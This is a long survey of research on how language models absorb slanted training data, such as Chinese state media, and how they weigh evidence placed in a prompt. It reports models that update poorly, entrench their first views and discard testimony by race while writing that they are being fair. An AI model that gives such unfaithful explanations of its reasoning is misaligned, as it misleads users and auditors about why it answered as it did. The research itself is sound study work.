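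A further test used factual questions that both versions could answer correctly. Models trained on "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. The training had changed how readily the models used their knowledge, but left the knowledge itself intact. Political training might similarly change which facts a model mentions without being asked.

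Attributing the reactions to someone else reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect fell from 22.0 points to 16.5 when the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and to 11.2 when they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet. A model may therefore absorb some of a politician's outlook from articles that only quote the politician.

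Replacing some of the reactions with ones that expressed a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral reactions. This fits Krestnikov's results on consistent errors.

"Belief" may still be too strong a word for what these models acquired, because their choices depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The model had largely learned a general preference for certain kinds of reply. The researchers also did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence, a test that would have shown more directly whether the training had distorted their updating.

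### State media in the training data

In both of these experiments, a language model wrote the slanted text. Governments also produce slanted text in enormous quantities, and much of it is free online. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed such text from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers. Five of their six studies deal with China. For these they collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

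The first study searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. It found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents. The share was higher among documents about politics, from 3 to 24 percent depending on the leader or institution they mentioned.

The matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. That comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

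Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. A filter that blocked official sites would therefore miss most of this text. A learner would also find it hard to recognise the copies and might count them as independent reports.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, and they might have removed the state articles from it. The second study therefore tested what their models had memorised. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often it produced a near copy of the rest. Five models produced near copies for 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other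 Chinese web pages.

One such phrase is an instruction to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses" and "strengthen the Four Confidences", which a model is unlikely to have produced by chance. The test is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but much weaker evidence about what the model believes, because a government's opponents can also recite its slogans.

### Adding state media to a model

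The third study changed the training data directly. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. One set was scripted news, and another was unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The last was a random sample of web pages, excluding anything that resembled the state articles. They then trained each version to answer questions, using mostly English examples, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer.

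After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. The researchers used at most 512 tokens of each article, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens, within the range at which Slocum's models began to accept a false claim. The 80 percent figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much. But scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated the answers one at a time instead of in pairs.

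In the published examples, the original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described Chinese socialism as a system that "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted state news also answered no but described the system as a hybrid, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still described China as an autocratic state.

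Ordinary web pages also made the model's answers more favourable overall, though less than scripted news did. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on web pages said they were and described the electoral system as multi-party. Removing pages that repeat official wording evidently does not remove everything that makes answers more favourable.

The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Teaching the model to answer questions in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The new documents probably had more influence because they came last in training, as Slocum's implanted facts did.

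### Asking in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese leader or institution it was about.

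They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

A second version of the test used language models as judges and covered more chatbots. Its figures for questions about China ranged from 69 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the more capable of the two. GPT-4o likewise showed a larger gap than GPT-3.5. If the more capable models had a more accurate picture of Chinese politics, that did not make their answers more consistent across languages. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

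The fifth study used questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, instead of questions written by the researchers. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a small sample of ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users wanted it to write something, such as a school essay. Such texts can end up online and in the training data of later models.

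### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. This criterion includes Italian and Turkmen but excludes English and Spanish, because media from many countries contribute to the text in those languages. The researchers asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in both the national language and English.

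In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, they differed little between the two languages or were less favourable in the national language. Comparing each national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave mostly the same pattern. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

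The models in the published study are now obsolete, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings hold. It also reports the same relationship for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The researchers have no evidence that governments set out to influence language models, but they expect some to try.

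### Testing the rival explanations

The Llama experiment is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data, so only it shows that state media causes favourable answers, and only in small open models. The fourth and fifth studies are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question, so they establish that asking in Chinese makes the answers more favourable without showing why. The first two studies describe what is in the training data, and the 37-country comparison is a correlation. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

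A model may instead reflect the views of the people who speak a language. Chinese speakers may think better of their government than English speakers do, with or without scripted news. The effect of ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment partly supports this explanation. The larger effect of scripted news suggests it is incomplete, but the researchers matched the articles only by broad topic, so the scripted ones may have contained more praise of national leaders.

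A stronger objection is that Llama's answers in this experiment followed overlaps between writing systems rather than the opinions of the people who use them. Scripted news from mainland China also made its answers more favourable in Japanese and in traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, although readers in Taiwan and Japan are not known for admiring the Chinese Communist Party. Both languages share written characters, and therefore tokens, with mainland Chinese. The effect was smaller in Korean, which shares fewer.

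The comparison across countries is harder to interpret, because countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth and in how much of their language is online. A model with a poor command of Turkmen, for example, might give bland, positive answers to any political question. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States in each language. They generally found no relationship between press freedom and how favourable the answers were, so a general tendency towards positive answers is unlikely to be the cause. The results also count against patriotism as the cause, since models did not favour the freest countries in those countries' own languages.

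Popular opinion and state control are also hard to separate in principle. State control of the press influences what citizens believe, and internet censorship influences which of them can publish their views. Under censorship, online text is a selected sample of opinion, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still misrepresent what people believe. Anonymous surveys could show whether a model's answers in a language are closer to what speakers of that language think or to what they publish.

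A model may also use the language of a question as a clue about who is asking. In a smaller exercise, Waight and colleagues asked models at what age a child should receive various vaccines, using the languages of 59 countries but naming no country. Their results suggest that a model is more likely to give a country's official schedule when few people outside that country speak its language. This is sensible, since a parent who asks in Finnish probably lives in Finland and needs the Finnish schedule. The same adjustment would not make sense for the question of whether China is an autocracy, because the answer does not depend on where the reader lives.

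*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the region where a company works affects its training data, the languages it supports and how it moderates answers, and that outsiders can rarely separate these influences. Waight and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two languages within one model. Chinese law also requires developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes this restriction from bias inherited through training data.

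### One belief or several voices

A chatbot that describes China's political system favourably in Chinese and critically in English may hold different beliefs in the two languages. Or it may hold one belief and have learned to describe the system differently depending on the language of the question. The audits fit both explanations because they record only the model's output in a single answer.

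The Llama experiment gives some support to the idea of separate voices. After training on the scripted articles, the model's answers shifted most in Chinese and less in languages that share fewer tokens with Chinese. If the articles had changed one belief that the model used in every language, the shifts should have been similar in size. By contrast, the false facts that Slocum's team implanted in English carried over to other languages. But their model was much larger, and Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that it may have linked the articles only weakly to what it had learned in English.

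Predictions would be a better test than descriptions. Two writers who agree on every fact about a country's elections can still disagree about whether to call it a democracy, but they must also agree on how likely a national newspaper is to print a call for the leader's resignation. Researchers could ask a model for many such probabilities in both languages. If the probabilities matched while the descriptions differed, the model would have the same picture of the country in both languages and only describe it differently. If the probabilities differed too, the language would be affecting the picture itself.

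Researchers could also challenge the model in each language, as Slocum's team did with the Kansas referendum, and see whether it keeps the favourable answer. A truth probe would provide a third kind of evidence. If its readings for a disputed claim stayed the same in both languages while the model's answers changed, the difference would probably lie in what the model asserts. Because Lampinen found that such readings can reverse within a conversation, researchers would first have to check that the probe works on undisputed facts in both languages.

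Researchers could ask the model, in Chinese, how an official newspaper and an independent historian would each answer. Describing both views correctly would show that the model can tell the sources apart, but not which one it believes. Slocum's Llama, for example, could recognise documents as untrustworthy and still absorb their claims.

The difference between the two accounts matters more to a developer than to someone who reads only Chinese, who sees only the Chinese answer either way. If the model already holds an accurate belief but expresses it only in English, changing how it answers could make it express that belief in Chinese too, without new training data. If Chinese questions draw on a different picture of the country, the developer has to change the data or the training. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the difference between languages by secretly translating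 every question into English. Users would then get the same answer in every language, with whatever slant the English-language text had given it.

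## How models weigh biased evidence given in a prompt

A slanted article can also reach a model after training, when a user pastes it into a conversation or a search tool retrieves it. The model's weights then stay fixed, and researchers running an experiment control all the evidence it receives. They can therefore ask for the model's answer before and after showing it a claim, and compare how much the answer changed with how much it should have changed given the claim.

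### Claims attributed to real news outlets

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) presents Learn2Discern, a test with about 670,000 trials. A program asks a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The model's reply is its prior. The program then tells the model that a named news outlet gave a certain figure, and asks again. The second reply is the posterior.

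The figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so four claims in five are false. The outlet is one of 132 real ones that vary in fame and reliability, and its reliability score combines several existing ratings of news sites. The program pairs outlets with figures at random, so the researchers can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the model's update. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and how much the claim improves on the prior:

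$$I = |\text{prior} - \text{truth}| - |\text{claim} - \text{truth}|.$$

If the truth is 40 and the model first answers 60, a claim of 40 is 20 closer to the truth than the model's answer (an improvement of 20), and a claim of 80 is 20 further away (an improvement of −20). A discerning model moves its answer further toward the claim of 40 than toward the claim of 80.

Across 13 models, the size of the update correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The true answers differ greatly in size between questions, which could hide an effect of the source, but the result was much the same when the researchers compared updates on the same question and the same kind of claim. The more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Ties count as half, so a model that often doesn't update will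 also score close to 50 percent.

The trials ended as follows:

| First answer | After the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |

Models with a wrong answer were slightly more likely to make it worse than to improve it. This result depends on the proportion of false claims in the test, and a model that read mostly accurate claims would do better.

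Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. A model can score below zero without preferring falsehoods. Suppose a model already has the right answer, 40, and always moves halfway to any figure it is given. It moves by 20 for a claim of 80 and by 40 for a claim of 120, so the less accurate claim produces the larger update.

GPT-5 kept 92 percent of its correct answers when given a false claim, the highest share of any model. But its source discernment, or ability to tell good outlets from bad ones, was about average at 0.032. Larger and newer models were likewise better than smaller and older ones at telling good claims from bad ones, but no better at judging outlets.

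Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons better can check a claim against information it already has, but that judging an outlet takes specific knowledge about that outlet. If so, a world model gives some protection on the subjects it covers but doesn't help in judging sources. The protection is also weakest where the model's initial answers are least accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, more accurate initial answers were associated with better updates, with a correlation of 0.58. The initial answers were 93 percent more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries.

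GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so the results don't cover models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

Keeping a correct answer can still reflect poor reasoning. A model that is 60 percent sure of a figure should often change its answer when a reliable outlet contradicts it, even if the figure is right. The test also records only one number per reply, so it misses cases in which the model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it.

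### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgement

A model might fail to discount an unreliable outlet because it doesn't know the outlet is unreliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To separate these causes, the researchers had models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer. The ratings correlated with the outlets' actual scores at 0.41, so the models had a fair idea of which outlets to trust. The size of the update correlated with the model's own rating at 0.46, but with the actual score at only 0.089.

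Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that both causes matter, since 0.46 is far below a perfect 1. That comparison is too strict, because an ideal reasoner's updates would also depend on how far the claim was from its prior. But 0.46 may also overstate how well the models did. The models rated the outlet after seeing the claim, so a model that found a figure absurd could have lowered its rating of the outlet to match.

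The researchers tried four prompts. Asking for a rating improved the models' source discernment, but not enough to make them good at it. Asking the models to think step by step improved two measures of how well they responded to the truth of a claim. Asking them to check their original answer and keep it if it was correct helped them defend correct answers. Telling them to treat the task as a Bayesian update improved source discernment, but they then updated too much in general and gave up more correct answers.

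A weakness of the basic prompt is that the user might misreport what an outlet said, so a model could reasonably ignore the outlet's reputation. The researchers therefore told two models that a web search had verified the quotation, or presented it as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment stayed about the same.

### Labels for kinds of source

Models with nothing else to go on do respond to the source of evidence when the sources differ greatly. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Because the subjects were invented, the models had no prior knowledge of them. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

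Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, and government ranked first overall. All the models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is consistent with the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern. Two conflicting tables rarely settle a question, but most models still chose one of the two answers when they could reply that the question had no answer.

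This ranking of sources often makes sense, since a civil registry is a good authority on a date of birth. But it would be a poor guide to whether a government's elections are fair. The ranking is also easy to override, since repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the models' preference, as if the repetitions were independent reports.

As in Learn2Discern, a model's assessment of a source didn't always match its use of that source. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant but was the opposite of the one the model had shown when resolving conflicts.

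### Hints with a stated accuracy

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how large an update should have been, which neither experiment above does. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options, followed by a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". They asked each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how the hint changed the probability of the answer it named.

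Suppose the prompt states that a predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By the formula that Kawada and Kellis derived for any source, hearing an option named should then raise its log-odds by

$$\log \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

This is zero when $r$ is 25 percent, because such a predictor does no better than chance. It is negative when $r$ is below 25 percent, so the hint should count against the option it names.

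When the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5 percent to 95 percent, the correct update rises by 5.89 in log odds, so the final odds should be about 360 times as high. The update rose by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B, a factor of about 4, and by 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, a factor of 1.5. Both models moved towards the answer the predictor named even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right.

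The models became less likely to choose an answer when a hint ruled it out directly. A professor's statement that "the answer is not (C)" lowered the log-odds of C by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models apparently could use an explicit denial but did not treat a suggestion from someone who is always wrong as a denial.

Describing the source as "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" greatly reduced its influence, but the hint still raised the log-odds of the named answer by about 0.44 on average, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25 to 34 percent. The dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2, enough to raise the same answer to about 70 percent. A friend's opinion had nearly the same effect as the dog's, and the professor's had a larger effect.

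The updates looked Bayesian in one respect. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior, and hints had a roughly constant effect on average for answers with starting probabilities between 10 and 90 percent. The models combined the hint with their own view in about the right form but gave the hint the wrong weight. That weight depended heavily on the question. Hints from a dog swayed models on mostly the same questions as hints from a friend, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

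These models have only a few billion parameters, because sampling so many answers from a large one would take a lot of compute. Guo and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Giving a witness no weight at all

A model can also err by ignoring useful testimony. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), a model judges whether coloured chips come from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It sees one chip. Another participant draws a second chip and reports its colour, and the model states how likely the report is to be truthful. The model isn't told that the reports are truthful 80 percent of the time.

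If each urn holds 80 percent of its own colour, a red chip that the model observes directly multiplies the odds on the red urn by 4. A report of red from this participant, who tells the truth 80 percent of the time, multiplies the odds by only about 2.1, because the report has a probability of 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) if the urn is red and 32 percent if it is blue. If the model estimates that the participant tells the truth half the time, the report should not change the odds.

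Models often gave a trust rating of exactly 0.5 instead of assessing the participant, and how often they did so depended on how the prompt described that person. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, gave 0.5 to 46 percent of participants described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white. When it did assess them, it rated the Black participants slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Across all sessions, the average rating was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants, although the evidence was identical.

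The written explanations often described this as fairness. The model would generate a statement that it was ignoring race, then discard the report along with the description. An audit that excluded these cases as neutral refusals would have found a small bias in favour of Black participants.

The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report in 1,320 sessions, while the larger GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports from white participants somewhat more often than reports from Black participants. Irrelevant details such as left-handedness also made several models more likely to discard a report.

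Instructions made matters worse. At low effort, Luna discarded 34 percent of reports from Black participants and 13 percent from white ones. A warning that the reports were "not always accurate" raised these figures to 72 and 37 percent. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna discarded 63 to 93 percent of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

### Track records work better than descriptions

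Letting the model see whether the reports were true did help. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds with the same participant. In each round, the program scored the model's estimate of the participant's truthfulness, then showed the model the participant's chip. Luna's estimates rose from about 0.51 at the start to 0.76 by the end, close to the true value of 0.8. In four of the five model configurations tested this way, the difference between estimates for Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02.

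Scoring without showing the chip did not help Luna, which discarded nearly every report in the first round and stayed at one half for all twelve rounds. More reports did not make up for the lack of an independent check, as the theory of unreliable sources predicts.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gives models a way to check each source's reliability in advance. The prompt describes two villagers who forecast a river's level, and it includes a log of their last twenty forecasts and the outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

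If rises and falls are equally likely, a forecast from someone who is right 90 percent of the time deserves about 90 percent credence, and one from someone who is right half the time deserves 50 percent. The correct gap is therefore about 40 points. Qwen's gap was close to that, and Llama's was less than half as large. Both results are far better than the near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern, where the models had to remember which outlets were reliable.

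The villagers also gave natural or spiritual explanations for local events, such as blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credence on natural explanations but almost no extra credence on spiritual ones. The difference persisted in four of those five models when Guan asked them to answer as residents of a world where spirits exist. This suggests that, in those four, the difference did not arise only because the models found spirits so improbable that even good testimony could raise the probability by just a few points.

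Models also gave the better forecaster less credit for natural explanations when he attributed his forecasts to a river spirit, although his record was just as good. This discount might be reasonable, since someone who is wrong about why he succeeds may be wrong about other causes. The models might also be biased against people who believe in spirits. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, because no one ever reveals what caused the fever.

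### Long conversations and long books

The models discussed so far each received a sentence or a short log. Conversations can run to many pages, and some chatbots carry material over from one conversation to the next. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a long task, and then asked again.

In one set of tasks, the model talked with another company's model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to help with possibly harmful requests. Either the two debated, or the other company's model tried to persuade the first, for instance by offering relevant facts. In the other set, the model read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, or researched the same subjects on the web, and then took positions on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated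 positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

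GPT-5 was the easiest to persuade, but its positions changed the least after web research. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some of the changes are probably ordinary variation.

The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 percent of cases after a debate. Models' stated views mostly changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, but their choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test could therefore miss much of the effect on a model's behavior.

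It is hard to say how much of this change was a mistake, because moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, and a person who debates one for ten rounds may have good reasons to change sides. Some of GPT-5's changes may also have been towards caution, since Claude often refused the risky requests and argued that they were harmful.

The reading results are easier to criticise. The models' stated views generally moved to the right after they read conservative books and to the left after progressive ones. The books included well-known works such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, whose arguments were very probably in the models' training data, so reading them again gave the models little new evidence. If a model's views move anyway, the choice of book is deciding its opinion, much as a biased sample would.

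Geng and colleagues tried to find which passages caused the effect by hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. This did not consistently reduce the effect, and showing the model only those sentences did not consistently reproduce it. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But their method selects sentences by similarity of meaning, so it might overlook an argument about individual liberty that bears on gun control without mentioning guns.

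If the conclusion is right, defences that check claims one at a time can fail, because a book's framing could change the model's views even if a fact-checker approved every sentence.

### Updates that can be predicted in advance

Even when the truth is unknown or disputed, researchers can test whether a model's updates are consistent with sound reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a sound reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident now.

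Suppose a learner is 80 percent sure that a river is polluted, and is waiting for a test that is right 80 percent of the time. The test will report pollution with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, and the learner will then be 94 percent sure. Otherwise it will drop to 50 percent. The average of the two outcomes is

$$0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.50 \approx 0.80,$$

which is where it started. Confirmation is more likely than contradiction, but contradiction would move the learner further, and the two effects cancel.

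The Martingale Score measures departures from this balance. Over many questions, the researchers fit a line

$$\text{update} = M \times \text{prior} + \text{constant},$$

and the slope $M$ is the score. Imagine a model that begins at 80 percent on half of its questions and at 20 percent on the rest. After reasoning, it averages 86 on the first group and 14 on the second. Its updates differ by 12 points for priors that differ by 60, so the score is 0.2. A sound reasoner would still average 80 and 20, although its answers to individual questions would move, and it would score zero. A positive score means that the model tends to argue itself further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

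The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o rated how strongly each stage of the reasoning favoured a conclusion. Of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which the model reasoned step by step, 51 had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView.

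These scores measure a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate. At 0.103 per step, a lean of 10 points away from the middle would grow to about 16 points after five steps, with no new evidence.

Telling a model to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 with an instruction to favour its initial view. Having two copies of the same model debate gave mixed results, with scores near zero on most forecasting questions but high on many paper reviews.

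In forecasting, higher scores went with worse answers, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than answering 50 percent every time. This is evidence against the possibility that models start with a hedge, such as "this seems somewhat likely", and grow more confident as they recall facts they already knew, since higher scores should then go with better answers. He et al. found no relationship between scores and accuracy for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality. Errors in the ratings of the initial belief don't explain the positive scores either. If a rating of the prior is too high by chance, the later rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down.

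He et al. did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, which are now the usual kind. They also tested only how a model responds to its own reasoning, not to new outside evidence.

### Too pliable and too entrenched

A model that gives way to a dog and also argues itself deeper into its first opinion may seem contradictory, but the two faults concern different parts of an update. For a sound reasoner,

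$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \text{weight of the evidence}.$$

A pliable model gives a worthless source nearly as much weight as a good one. An entrenched model exaggerates its existing log-odds, in effect multiplying them by more than one each time it reasons. The same model can make both errors.

Learn2Discern and the Martingale study both tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Learn2Discern, the models barely distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones, and in the Martingale study, their reasoning about ChangeMyView questions entrenched their initial opinions. Tran found a similar mix of resistance and susceptibility to influence in Qwen2.5-7B.

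The two errors could also reinforce each other. Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent probability to a river being polluted, and its own reasoning multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 65 percent. A user then pastes in the accused company's denial, which is very weak evidence. The model treats it as fairly strong evidence and divides the odds by 4, which lowers the probability to about 31 percent. Another round of reasoning multiplies the new log-odds by 1.5 and lowers the probability to 24 percent. The model's reasoning now favors the company and looks like independent support for the denial. The studies measured the two errors separately, so whether they compound like this in practice is a guess.

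This is also why the problem is so hard to fix by telling a model to be more open or more sceptical. Such an instruction changes how much the model updates in general, when it should update more on some sources and less on others. The Bayesian prompt in Learn2Discern made models abandon more correct answers, and the warning in the urn game made Luna stop responding to the evidence. A single standard for which sources to consult has a similar weakness, because the right standard depends on how much the model has already learned about the subject.

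### Motivated reasoning and partisan personas

Neither fault is ideological in itself. An entrenched model would be as likely to keep a mistaken belief about a bridge as one about immigration. Psychologists who study ideological updating in people call it motivated reasoning.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of human motivated reasoning with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law, and some were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them more likely to agree with their party. Other studies varied how polarised an issue appeared to be, or added politicised claims about technologies such as fracking.

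No model's answers matched the human pattern closely. GPT-4o mini's answers correlated moderately with people's in the energy study (0.53) but negatively in another (−0.26). The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions followed theirs. For o3-mini, the most consistent model, the correlation between opinions and ratings was about 0.67 in each of two studies, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for people.

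This doesn't show that the models were impartial. A reminder of party loyalty works on people who have a party, and the models had no assigned party in the main experiments. A perfectly fair reasoner would also not match people who favour their own side.

Many models also declined to answer, more often under some conditions than others. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four studies. As in the urn game, excluding missing answers could hide a bias in what a model will answer.

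Giving a model a political identity has a clearer effect. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the tweets used techniques such as slogans, name-calling and appeals to fear. Models playing a typical social media user rated these tweets 2.10 on average and the other tweets 2.92.

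The models gave tweets without such techniques nearly the same score whether they were told that they were left-leaning users (3.36) or right-leaning users (3.43). They gave tweets that used the techniques 2.41 as left-leaning users and 3.43 as right-leaning users. The gap was smaller for passages from news articles. Antelmi and colleagues do not claim to have measured a change in belief. The models may only have been predicting how such a user would respond, and the tweets with and without the techniques may also have differed in which side of the war they supported.

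Larger models take on a political identity more fully. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models answer a 62-statement political questionnaire while playing 200,000 invented characters. Most of the character descriptions had no explicit political label. Answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14 to 35 percent of the questionnaire's political map, while answers from models with 70 billion or more covered up to 49 percent. When the researchers added an explicit label, every large model moved in the intended direction, but three of the four small models moved the wrong way on economic questions when told to be left-wing and libertarian.

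Greater capability therefore doesn't make a model's political answers more stable when a prompt assigns it a side. It probably makes the model better at predicting what someone on that side would say. Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical figure changed a model's answers far more than it changed the model's internal representations of what was true, and the same may hold for playing a partisan. A character can still affect how the model treats evidence during a conversation. Researchers could test this by giving a model playing a partisan a study with its conclusion reversed, then asking the model about the facts out of character.

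## When the training reward favours a conclusion

Partisans benefit from reaching one conclusion rather than another. Reinforcement learning can give a machine learning system a similar incentive, because it strengthens any output that scores highly, whether or not it is true. A system trained only to predict text has no such incentive. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that motivated reasoning in people also comes from reinforcement learning.

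### Lions and tax returns

Alexander infers that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but not the parts that handle perception. Through ordinary reinforcement learning, someone who visits a place full of lions and gets mauled should become less inclined to make such plans. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual cortex learned in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would get eaten.

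The boundary is blurred because finding things out takes action. Most people who glimpse a yellowish shape would turn their head to see whether it is a lion. Yet many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes dread opening their tax software to check. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes or politics relies partly on processes that reward can train. If that part is small, reward cannot teach a person to believe that their taxes are paid, but it can still teach them not to check. Judging whether a political programme worked involves many similar choices, such as which sources to read and whether to excuse a failure.

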